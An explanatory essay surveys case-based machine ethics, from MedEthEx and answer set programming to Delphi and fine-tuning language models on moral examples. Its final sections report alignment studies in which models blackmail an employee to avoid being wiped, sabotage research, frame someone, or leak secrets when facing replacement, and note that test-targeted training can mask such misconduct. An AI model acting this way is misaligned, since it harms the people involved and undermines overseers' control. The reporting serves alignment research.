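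The other main reasons for using inductive logic programming are that it can learn from a few examples and that people can read the rules it learns. Cases on which ethicists agree are scarce, and many statistical methods need far more than four or six cases. A doctor who wants to know why MedEthEx recommends trying again can look up the clause that applied and the judged case behind it. If clause 3 applied, that case is the one about the cancer patient, and the doctor can consider whether the present patient is similar. Dyoub and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people could not work out a concept from the data themselves but could apply the definition that an inductive logic programming system had learned.

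Anderson and Anderson considered two alternatives, support vector machines and decision trees. Support vector machines, a statistical method for sorting examples into classes, can handle relationships that weights cannot, but their models have almost no explanatory power. Decision trees produce readable rules, but the rule Anderson and Anderson derived from a tree trained on the driving cases covered fewer new cases than GenEth's and was harder to understand.

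### How much the experts have already done

It is impressive that four cases are enough to settle 18, but most of the answers follow from the experts' scores. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal even when the patient will probably die, the doctor should surely accept one when less is at stake. Case 1 therefore settles the other eight fully autonomous refusals without any learning, as long as more harm or benefit always counts in favour of trying again. The same reasoning from cases 2, 3 and 4 settles four more.

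That leaves only two of the 14 remaining cases in which the program's answer is a guess. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent some or severe harm but would not improve the patient's quality of life. Clause 3 covers them because nothing in training required the program to raise the clause's bound for beneficence. Anderson and colleagues admit that extending a clause beyond its training case can be "somewhat speculative", and they would revise the clause if it turned out to cover a negative case.

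The experts have also settled much of the ethics before the program receives any numbers. The patients in cases 1 and 3 both refuse treatment because of a belief that their doctors probably don't share. One belief is a long-standing religious conviction and the other is a denial of the evidence. Someone has to decide that the first decision is fully autonomous and the second is not, but the program receives only a 2 and a 1. If a hospital's staff disagreed about religious refusals, they could get opposite recommendations from the same four clauses.

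Anderson and colleagues can reply that the interface helps doctors score such cases consistently, and that the experts do not have to say how to weigh the duties against each other. This is fair, since most people find it easier to judge the cancer patient than to write a general rule for every refusal, and the written rule lets them see what their verdicts commit them to. But the program itself contributes little in MedEthEx. It contributes more in the driving example, where there are more features and they conflict in more ways.

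In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi also doubt that anyone can grade duties on a scale from 2 to −2. Their programs instead use plain facts about a situation, such as whether a sales claim is relevant to what the customer asked.

### Rules with exceptions

Dyoub and her co-authors write their rules in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that handles exceptions well. A rule's conclusion can depend on some fact not being known, and it no longer follows if that fact is added later. People often reason about ethics this way. They may think lying is wrong, for instance, but make an exception if the truth would put someone in danger.

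In an example from *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022), a care home resident called Carla asks a robot to take insulin for her from another resident, Dave. The robot has never had this request before, so it consults its human teacher, who asks if it knows whether Dave is diabetic. If he is, taking his insulin could harm him.

The robot learns from six judged situations in which someone has insulin. In three of them the robot knows that the person is not diabetic, and the teacher says that taking the insulin is not unethical. In the other three it has no such information, and the teacher says that taking it is unethical. A learning program called XHAIL then works in three steps. It collects the three verdicts of "unethical", lists the permitted conditions that held in each of those situations, and looks for the simplest general rule that explains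 all six verdicts. With the variable names changed for readability, the result is:

unethical(takeInsulinFrom, P, T) ← person(P), time(T), not notdiabetic(P, T)

The arrow means "if". Under this rule, taking insulin from person P at time T is unethical if the robot does not know at that time that P is not diabetic. The robot must therefore leave the insulin alone until it knows that P is not diabetic, whereas a rule against taking insulin from people known to be diabetic would let it take insulin from anyone whose condition it did not know. One resident appears twice in the training data with different verdicts, because the robot only finds out later that he is not diabetic.

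Here too, the experts supply much of the rule. The only kind of fact XHAIL could use in its conditions was whether the robot knows that the person is not diabetic. The teacher had already identified the relevant feature in the question, and the program only had to learn whether it counted for or against.

XHAIL also has to relearn its rules from all the examples whenever someone adds a new one, and it slows down as examples accumulate. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) therefore uses ILED, a program that revises its existing rules, for a customer service chatbot. In the first training example, the chatbot advertises a product as a healthy way to lose weight without evidence, and the trainer marks this as unethical. ILED starts with the rule that every answer is unethical. After an example of an acceptable answer backed by evidence, it narrows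 the rule to answers without supporting evidence. A later example is an unethical answer that plays on emotions and spreads a false belief, followed by an acceptable one that plays on emotions but spreads no false belief. ILED then adds a second rule, that spreading a false belief is unethical.

This resembles how GenEth adds and tightens clauses, but it uses facts instead of degrees, so no one has to decide whether a harm deserves a 1 or a 2. However, a conflict between a small harm and a serious loss of autonomy is harder to express, because someone has to define separate facts for "small" and "serious".

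### Work since 2025

Some of the closest successors to this approach are in law, where courts have already produced large collections of judged cases. In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) translated articles of the Italian Criminal Code into answer set programming by hand, then used a program called ILASP to learn further rules from earlier judgments. They used about 22 judgments for most groups of articles and 70 for the largest. One learned rule is that a person who slaps someone else has caused them damage. The system marks any conclusion that relies on a learned rule, since past judgments are only suggestions in Italian law. It also flags contradictions, as when one court counted neck pain as an illness and another did not.

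Their experiments show how much such a program can depend on what people write for it. For beatings and personal injury, learning took about a quarter of a second when ILASP only had to choose from 21 candidate rules written by experts. When they gave it only the building blocks, it assembled 93,996 candidates itself and learning took about nine minutes. For some other groups of articles, generating the candidates automatically would have needed more memory than the computer had. Dovier and colleagues acknowledge that translating the law by hand can become a bottleneck.

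*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) adds learned rules to agents that learn by trial and error. In a simulation, an agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could push off, and people who have fallen into the water and will drown without help. If the agent ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was in the water. The agent then adds a rule linking that reason to a duty to rescue. It can also learn which of two duties takes priority when it cannot fulfil both. In the first experiments, the agent learned to reason about its duties and act on them.

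MedEthEx has to infer from the verdicts which considerations were decisive, whereas the judge gives Dargasz's agent a reason with every correction. This takes more work from the judge but makes the agent less likely to pick up on an irrelevant detail. In the experiments, the judge was a program with fixed rules, so its feedback was probably more consistent than a group of people's would be. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which describes the same kind of feedback, leaves inconsistent judgments to future research.

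Other recent work improves the learning programs. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes FOLD, a family of algorithms that learn rules with exceptions from small data sets and are about as accurate as deep learning. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) presents a model that can produce rules from examples in a new subject without further training. Its rules have the same either/or structure as GenEth's. These tools could make it much easier to find a rule, but people would still have to describe and judge the cases.

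*Towards practical ethics for AI* (Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a modular framework for deriving ethical rules from experience and illustrates it with medical cases. A year earlier, Dyoub and Lisi had returned to the patient who refuses treatment in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), which imagines a care robot whose patient rejects her medicine. Their system uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "her condition is severe" can be partly true. It uses the severity of the patient's illness and her mental condition to estimate the risk of physical harm. The robot then accepts the refusal, tries again later or tries again at once. The design allows for learning, but in the current version experts write the rules by hand.

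These rules can lead to different decisions from MedEthEx. If a patient who refuses her medicine is seriously ill but in good mental condition, the robot rates the risk as medium and tries again later. MedEthEx would accept the refusal as long as it was fully autonomous. The robot's rules cannot make this distinction because they have no separate score for autonomy. When Dyoub and Lisi compared the rules with a reference model built from experts' advice, they found that the rules also left out the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. In the reference model, the robot accepts a low-risk refusal only if the long-term consequences are also minor.

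## Judging a new case by its resemblance to old ones

A program can also store the judged cases without working out a rule. When a new patient refuses treatment, it finds the most similar stored case and gives the same verdict. This is the reasoning "by proximity" that Cointe and colleagues criticized.

The simplest version is the nearest-neighbour method. It treats each case as a point whose coordinates are its features. For a new case x and a stored case y with n features each, a common measure of how far apart they are is

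d(x, y) = (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²

This is the square of the ordinary straight-line distance, and leaving out the square root doesn't change which case is nearest. Some versions combine the verdicts of several near neighbours, but one neighbour is enough when there are only a few judged cases.

### Four patients as neighbours

The four training cases of MedEthEx are a convenient test. Anderson and colleagues did not use them this way, so the following calculation is new.

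Three numbers describe each refusal: the harm that the treatment would prevent (0 to 2), the benefit it would bring (0 to 2), and the patient's autonomy (2 if the decision is fully autonomous, otherwise 1). Suppose a patient who fully understands her situation refuses tablets that would probably prevent a severe stroke. They would not make her daily life any better, so her case is (2, 0, 2). MedEthEx's rule is to accept any fully autonomous refusal. The nearest-neighbour method compares her with the four earlier patients:

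| Earlier patient | Harm, benefit, autonomy | Verdict | Distance | Distance with autonomy × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons | (2, 2, 2) | Accept | 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 |
| 2. Believes rumours about a drug | (0, 1, 1) | Accept | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 4 + 1 + 9 = 14 |
| 3. Denies that he has cancer | (1, 1, 1) | Try again | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 9 = 11 |
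| 4. Refuses surgery, probably from depression | (0, 2, 1) | Try again | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 | 4 + 4 + 9 = 17 |

With all three features counting equally, her nearest neighbour is the man who denies that he has cancer, so the doctor should try again. The method can also go wrong in the other direction. Suppose a man turns down a life-saving drug, from which he would gain a great deal, because he has confused it with another one. His case is (2, 2, 1), at distance 1 from the religious patient's and 2 from the cancer patient's, so the doctor would accept his refusal and he might die.

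The method gives the same answer as the published rule on nine of the 14 cases that MedEthEx did not train on. In four of the five errors, it would challenge a fully autonomous refusal. The fifth error is the case of the man who confused two drugs.

Multiplying the autonomy score by 3 before measuring the distances corrects all five errors without creating new ones. Any multiplier above 2 would do the same. Two patients can differ by at most 2 in harm and 2 in benefit, so a multiplier above 2 makes the step from partial to full autonomy count for more than the largest possible difference in either. Giving autonomy that much weight is a controversial moral judgment, even though it looks like a choice of units.

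The four cases provide no basis for choosing a multiplier. Each stored case is at distance zero from itself, so every multiplier fits all four perfectly. A common check is to leave out each case in turn and judge it by the other three, but both versions then get all four wrong. Each case contains information that the other three don't, which is useful for learning a rule from a few examples but bad for a method that relies on close neighbours. The multiplier of 3 works here because someone who already knew the answers chose it.

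With this method, adding a judged case requires no retraining, and a doctor who doubts a recommendation can look at the earlier patient's case it was based on. But the doctor also needs to know why the program treats the two patients as alike.

### Comparing reasons instead of coordinates

A human casuist can explain what two cases have in common and how they differ. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a program that writes such explanations for pairs of dilemmas about telling the truth. In one dilemma, a client asks Victor, a young lawyer, to handle a complicated transaction, and Victor must decide whether to tell the client that he has never done one of that kind. In another, Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months too old, and must decide whether to ignore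 it.

Truth-Teller does not read these stories. It receives a structured description of the people involved, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each. The relationships come from a list of about 80 kinds, and the reasons belong to a hierarchy with four general reasons at the top: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. The program then works in four phases:

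1. It matches up the reasons in the two cases. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams deserve a game played by the rules. Both are matters of fairness, so they match. Terry also has a reason to set the children an example of honesty, which nothing in Victor's case matches.
2. It judges how strong the reasons are. Fairness is a stronger reason for Victor, because a client places a high level of trust in a lawyer. But one of Victor's reasons for honesty is selfish, since he may hope to win the client's goodwill, whereas Terry's reasons are all altruistic.
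3. It chooses which similarities and differences to mention, depending on how comparable the dilemmas are.
4. It writes the comparison in English.

When it compares Victor's dilemma with Terry's, Truth-Teller gives one argument that Victor has the stronger case for telling the truth and another that Terry does. In a third dilemma, Josh meets a murderer who has killed two of his three ex-wives and wants to know where the third one lives. For this case, the program instead starts with the danger to her life and reports that Josh's dilemma is difficult to compare with Victor's.

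McLaren and Ashley avoid numerical weights when they compare reasons. They count one reason as stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it is ahead in at least one other respect, such as trust or altruism, and behind in none. Nobody has to decide how much trust is worth relative to altruism, but some pairs of reasons can't be ranked.

Five professional ethicists graded 20 of the program's comparisons mixed with two written by people, one by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor. The ethicists knew that people had written some of the texts, but not which ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, the program averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. The two human texts averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8. Two of the program's comparisons scored higher than the weaker human text on all three measures. McLaren and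 Ashley admit that two human texts are too few for a proper comparison, and those texts did not cover the same pairs of cases as the program's. Several of the ethicists also complained that the program's comparisons never discussed what would change if the facts were different, as a human casuist usually would.

Truth-Teller gives no verdict on what anyone should do. McLaren and Ashley regard practical ethics as a field where people must justify their decisions by argument but cannot prove them correct. Its descriptions of dilemmas contain reasons for both options but no expert verdict, so the program has no verdict to carry over from one case to another.

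McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, does use decided cases, which come from the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body with its own code of ethics. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, a user describes a new dilemma in a special Ethics Transcription Language, and SIROCCO searches its stored cases for relevant details. It then lists the provisions of the code and the earlier cases that seem most relevant. It was built mainly to test whether a program could find them, and the user still has to make the decision. This makes a bad match less dangerous, because an engineer can ignore an irrelevant precedent, whereas a patient may suffer if a program acts on one. But an engineer may not notice that the program has missed an important precedent.

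Both programs need people to translate each story into a formal description. Newer systems can use language models for part of this work. Rauch's *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* presents ProEthica, a system under development that combines language models with a structured vocabulary of professional roles. Its demonstration uses the same code of ethics for engineers and the decisions of the society's Board of Ethical Review.

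### Neural networks and particularism

A designer can also let a neural network learn the measure of similarity by adjusting its weights until its answers fit the verdicts. Marcello Guarini trained small networks to classify cases of killing and letting die, and then gave them new cases. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, he wanted to find out whether such networks could put particularism into practice. Jonathan Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how people can tell right from wrong without relying on principles.

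The suggestion is reasonable because nobody gives the network a principle. Guarini used simple recurrent networks, which take in a description piece by piece and keep a trace of what came before, so the effect of a feature can depend on its context, as Dancy's view requires.

But a network can follow something like a principle even if nobody programmed one into it. As it learns to classify cases, it arranges them in a space where those it treats alike lie close together. Guarini later analysed such a space and found its structure hard to explain in purely holistic terms, while contributory principles like Ross's helped to make sense of it. In 2006, he had concluded from the first networks that particularists have some legitimate insights but may underestimate the importance of certain kinds of principles.

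Guarini developed the argument in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010). Similarity comes in degrees and has several dimensions, so anyone who argues by analogy needs some idea of what those dimensions are. He sees contributory principles as attempts to name these dimensions, provided the principles are short and simple enough for a person to take in. He doubts that Dancy's particularism can explain why a new case is more similar to one earlier case than to another.

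The stroke patient illustrates his point. A doctor explaining why she is more like the religious patient than the man who denies his cancer would say that she and the religious patient both understand what they are refusing, and that this matters a great deal. This comes close to stating a contributory principle about autonomy. A particularist could answer that autonomy matters this much only in cases like these, and that an experienced doctor sees the resemblance without consulting any scale. That may be true of the doctor, but a program has to be given a scale or learn one, and if a network learns one, its designer may not be able to say what it is.

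Guarini also considered testing classifications with contrast cases, which differ in only one respect. If killing in self-defence is acceptable and killing for money is not, the motive must make the difference. Such pairs can show what a network responds to, but someone has to think of the right ones.

### Precedents that bind

Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States decide cases partly by precedent. The philosopher John Horty has developed exact models of how an earlier decision constrains a later one, and *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes two of them. In both, a case consists of factors that each favour one side.

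In the result model, an earlier decision binds any later case that is at least as strong for the side that won. The later case must contain every factor that favoured the winner, and no opposing factor that was missing from the earlier case. In symbols, let F(s) be the factors for the winning side in the earlier situation s, and A(s) the factors against it. The decision binds a new situation t if

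F(s) ⊆ F(t) and A(t) ⊆ A(s)

where ⊆ means "is contained in".

Suppose a hospital's ethics committee considers a woman who refuses an operation. Her refusal rests on a mistake and her family has pressed her to refuse, which both favour trying again. The operation is painful and she has already refused it twice, which both favour accepting. The committee decides that the doctor should try again. Later a man refuses the same operation. He has made the same mistake, his family is pressing him too, and the operation would save his life. It would be painful for him as well, but he has not refused before. The verdict follows in three steps:

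1. The committee has decided that a mistake and family pressure together outweigh pain and two earlier refusals.
2. The man's case has both of those factors in favour of trying again, and a third one as well. The only factor on the other side is pain.
3. The doctor must therefore try again.

The second verdict follows deductively from the first decision and the list of factors, so nobody has to measure how similar the two patients are.

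Suppose a third patient has made the same mistake and would find the operation painful, but her family has not interfered. The result model leaves the committee free to decide either way, because family pressure may have decided the first case. Horty's other model, the reason model, also records which factors justified a decision. If the committee tried again with the first woman because she was mistaken, it ranked the mistake alone above the pain and the two refusals together, and it must follow that ranking in the third case too.

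The committee can again decide either way if a new factor appears on the other side, such as a risk that further discussion would endanger a patient with a weak heart. Its decision then adds another ranking that later decisions must respect. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty shows that this approach is equivalent to an apparently different one, in which courts lay down rules and may later narrow them, as long as the narrower rules still give the earlier verdicts. He argues that courts are really building up a shared ranking of reasons, one decision at a time.

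Ilaria Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit have proposed building machine ethics on the reason model. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) summarises Canavotto's talk about the proposal, which discussed a robot childminder as a possible application. The method suits a household because nobody has to write a complete set of rules in advance. Two parents could each settle questions as they came up, and the robot would have to respect the decisions of both.

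MedEthEx uses degrees instead of factors that are either present or absent, but the same reasoning works. It settled 12 of the 14 unseen cases without any learning, including all five that the nearest-neighbour method got wrong with equal weights. A program could therefore apply the precedents first and measure distances only in the two cases the precedents don't settle. It would then give the same answer as MedEthEx's rule every time, without anyone choosing a multiplier.

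But the deduction has its own assumptions. Someone must know which side each factor favours, and the factor must favour that side in every case. Dancy would object that two earlier refusals may be evidence of a settled conviction in one patient and of growing fear in another. The precedents must also be consistent. If a committee has ranked the same two reasons in opposite orders, the program has no clear ranking to follow.

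Precedents will also settle far fewer cases when there are many factors. MedEthEx has only three duties, so most of its cases are easy to rank against one another. With 30 factors, a new case will often contain something favouring the other side that no earlier decision covers. The model then gives no verdict, and the program can at least use this as a signal to ask a person.

### Precedents for people and language models

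Horty's models need a list of factors for every case. *Case Law Grounding*, by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, describes a method that works with ordinary text. A program retrieves the past cases closest in meaning to the new one. It compares cases using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent meaning. A person or a language model then marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable, and the program derives the verdict from the decisions in the precedents.

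Chen and Zhang tested this on two tasks. One was deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was rating the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, in line with the views of two groups who had seen toxic content online, one of which had also been a target of it. They recruited 35 people from the Reddit communities and 60 from a survey platform. Some participants used 15 retrieved cases for each decision, and others used the existing written guidelines. Language models did the tasks both ways. The researchers then counted how often the decisions matched those the community or group had already made.

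| Group | Gain for people (percentage points) | Gain for language models (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: seen but not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity: seen and targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The gains are large, but they do not show that cases are better than rules in general. The precedents came from the same data as the decisions Chen and Zhang used for scoring, so they contained information about each group's habits that the guidelines may have left out. Rules learned from those precedents, as GenEth's would be, might have done better than the guidelines.

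After marking the relevant precedents, each participant also made a final decision, which did not have to follow those precedents. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions made with the written guidelines. The improvement appeared only when the chosen precedents determined the verdict. In AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict, free decisions were 20 percentage points better than decisions made with the guidelines, while binding precedents made no significant difference. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's unusual tolerance of doubtful content contributed to its different results, but they did not have enough data to test this.

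Accuracy also depended on the number of retrieved cases. With only one or three, it was unpredictable, because a small change in the ranking could exclude the one relevant precedent. Three or five cases were enough in some groups, but in Games accuracy was still improving at ten.

Retrieving more cases helps because similarity in meaning is only a rough guide to moral relevance. "She understands that she will die without the drug" and "She does not understand that she will die without the drug" are almost the same sentence, so a program may well retrieve one as a match for the other. The person or model that marks the precedents has to detect the difference and treat the patient's understanding as morally relevant.

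## Training language models on moral examples

Developers can also train a language model on judged cases, so that it gives verdicts without looking up precedents. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. It first learns from a large amount of general text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples.

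Suppose one example describes the patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, and ends with the verdict "accept". Before fine-tuning, the model might give that word a probability of 0.3. The usual measure of its error, called the loss, is

loss = −ln p(verdict | description)

which is about 1.2 when p is 0.3. The training program works out how a small change to each of the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, would affect the loss. It then adjusts them all slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many adjustments the probability might be 0.9 and the loss about 0.1. If the example also contains an explanation, the program adds up the loss for every token, so a long explanation can change the parameters more than a one-word verdict does.

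The model uses the same parameters for every patient, so training on one case also changes its answers to others. This is how the model generalises, but training never produces a readable list of clauses. A doctor can ask the model for its reasons, but the reply is also predicted text and may not describe what produced the verdict. Cointe and colleagues' criticism that the agent's knowledge is not explicit applies much more to these models than to MedEthEx.

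Developers can also use reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### ETHICS and Delphi

ETHICS is an early collection of moral scenarios for training and testing language models. It has sections on justice, deontology (the ethics of duties), virtue, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The Delphi model was trained on 1.7 million crowd judgments. About 21,000 of these came from the common-sense section of ETHICS, and about 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday situations.

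Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time on judgments it had not seen in training. GPT-4's answers matched 79.5% of the time without examples in its prompt, while adding examples to the prompt raised the older GPT-3's rate from 60.2% to 82.8%. The comparison favours Delphi because its test questions came from the same collections as its training examples, so it could also learn those crowdworkers' habits.

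Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only a thousandth of its training data. The other 99.9% added about six percentage points, which suggests that the model already had much of the necessary knowledge before training on moral verdicts. Jiang and colleagues also trained Delphi on 100 examples from each section of ETHICS. Its accuracy was between 2.5% and 100.9% higher, in relative terms, than that of the models it was built on. The common-sense section was a weaker test than the others because Delphi had already trained on examples from it.

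The failures became public soon after the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay, but spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors easily elicited racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and the website had a disclaimer within days.

Jiang and colleagues later measured some of these problems. They combined 213 descriptions of people with 38 human rights to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them overall, but with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. Ambiguous wording caused some of these errors, since the error rate fell to 0.2% when the statements said that people "should have" a right instead of that they "have" it. Delphi also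 rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive.

They tried two remedies. For Delphi+, they collected new crowd judgments on questions that the public version had got wrong, which cut the 1.3% error rate to 0.7%. The other remedy, a hybrid system, puts some explicit reasoning back. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it works in four steps:

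1. It rephrases the sentence and splits it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. It collects a verdict on each part from Delphi, and further verdicts from ten written moral principles, such as "do not kill".
3. It links verdicts that support or contradict one another.
4. It looks for the set of verdicts that violates the fewest of these logical links, and takes its answer from that set.

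A person can inspect the links and see which verdicts the system discarded. But most of the verdicts come from a network whose workings nobody can read, so it is easier to see how the hybrid combined the verdicts than how the network produced them.

### Examples that include reasons

Delphi only describes what people would say about an action. More recently, researchers have trained models that act, for example by reading a company's email and sending replies. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares several kinds of training example for such models.

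The main tests put a model in a fictional situation where misconduct would help it reach its goal. In one, the model has been told to serve American interests. It learns from company emails that an employee, Kyle, is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The model is counted as misbehaving if it uses the affair to blackmail him. In the other two tests, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three tests.

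Kutasov and colleagues blame the misconduct on a gap in the model's training. Almost all of its training in good conduct was in ordinary chats without software tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. As evidence, they found that misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

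The researchers first tried training on situations much like the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to act unethically, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

For the next version, the researchers added instructions when generating the responses, then removed the instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to think carefully, be honest and open, and respect rules and human decisions. The assistant declined in both the earlier and the new transcripts, but in the new ones it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons.

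| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Assistant declines a temptation | about 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant declines and discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% is the most important result for anyone collecting judged cases. It suggests that a verdict without reasons leaves out much of what an expert could teach, at least when the learner is a language model. An ethicist who writes "accept, because she understands that she may die and has held this view for years" may teach the model much more than one who writes only "accept".

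But the added instructions may have changed the assistant's conduct as well as its reasons. In one published example, the assistant explains itself more fully, but it also decides to document an unfair performance measure and object to it through the proper channels. An experiment that changed only the reasons and kept the conduct identical would separate their effects.

### Giving advice instead of resisting temptation

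In the last kind of example in the table, a user describes an ethically unclear situation in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The assistant faces no temptation itself and gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples worked as well on the three tests as 85 million tokens of examples in which the assistant resists temptation. After training on the advice examples, the model considered five options in its reasoning about the Kyle scenario, rejected blackmail as manipulative, and decided to accept the shutdown.

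The advice-trained model also did best on an automated audit for many kinds of misconduct. Training on material close to the tests reduced misconduct on the tests but not on audits of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues consider that risky, because most of the problem remains but the tests no longer show it. They see the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the tests. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

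The advice examples did not come from a panel of experts. Anthropic has a written constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why, and the examples came from it in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. For each section, generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
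4. Have Claude review and improve the message.
5. Generate a response, with instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole exchange next to the relevant section, and rewrite the response to fit it better.

Skipping step 4 made little difference. Skipping step 6 left misconduct at 19%, barely below the original 22%. The advice format alone therefore has very little effect, and almost all of the gain depends on the quality of the answers.

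In this procedure, people write the principles first and a model derives the cases and verdicts from them, which reverses the order that Toulmin's commissioners followed. This makes examples easy to produce, but any mistake in the constitution, or in the model's interpretation of it, will appear in thousands of examples. A hospital that wanted to use its own ethicists' judgment would have to include them in the procedure, perhaps in place of Claude at step 6.

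### Learning from documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. None of this text contained examples of an assistant answering a user. The stories did not mention blackmail or imitate the tests. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations and described how the character kept calm, set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism.

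In one experiment, training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 of the stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the stories' psychological content matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would work as well.

Models also learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from question-and-answer chats with the same information. But models, even Claude Opus 4.5, still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think.

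Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied small and medium-sized Claude models and cannot fully explain why documents work better than chats. They also say that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the misconduct tests does not guarantee safety in every situation.

### The same examples, different values

An experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what such documents do. The researchers took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, and trained each on a different set of documents about its intended values. One set explained cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things, and the other explained them by a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, in which an assistant expresses these preferences.

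The two models then generalised differently. The first model's answers favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second's were more pro-American on economic and cultural questions. Both models were fine-tuned on the same chats about cheese, so the difference had to come from the documents. Models trained on the documents but not the chats showed the intended values less strongly, so the chats also contributed.

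A little probability theory explains why the examples could not settle the matter. Let A be the rule "prefer affordable things", B the rule "prefer American things" and E the cheese examples. By Bayes' theorem,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If both rules predict every example equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the examples don't change the odds between the rules. A learner that starts out considering A four times as likely as B will still do so after a thousand cheese examples. Language models do not carry out this calculation explicitly, but the point applies to any learner.

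A case on which the possible rules disagree, such as a cheap French cheese or an expensive American one, would help, but more examples like the existing ones would not. Li and colleagues' documents are useful when nobody has thought of such a case, or when there are too many possible rules to eliminate one by one.

Models can also learn a rule that nobody intended. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds. The model then expressed nineteenth-century opinions, including that a woman's place is in the home.

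Li and colleagues then tested their method on misconduct, using two larger models from the Qwen family. In the tests, the model acts as a company's email agent, receives information that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. They first trained the models on documents that explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, then on simple conversations that followed the same principles.

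| Model | No extra training | Conversations with written reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are rates of misconduct. Documents alone reduced misconduct much less than the combination did. But with enough training conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero without any documents, so the advantage of using documents may shrink when developers can do a lot of fine-tuning.

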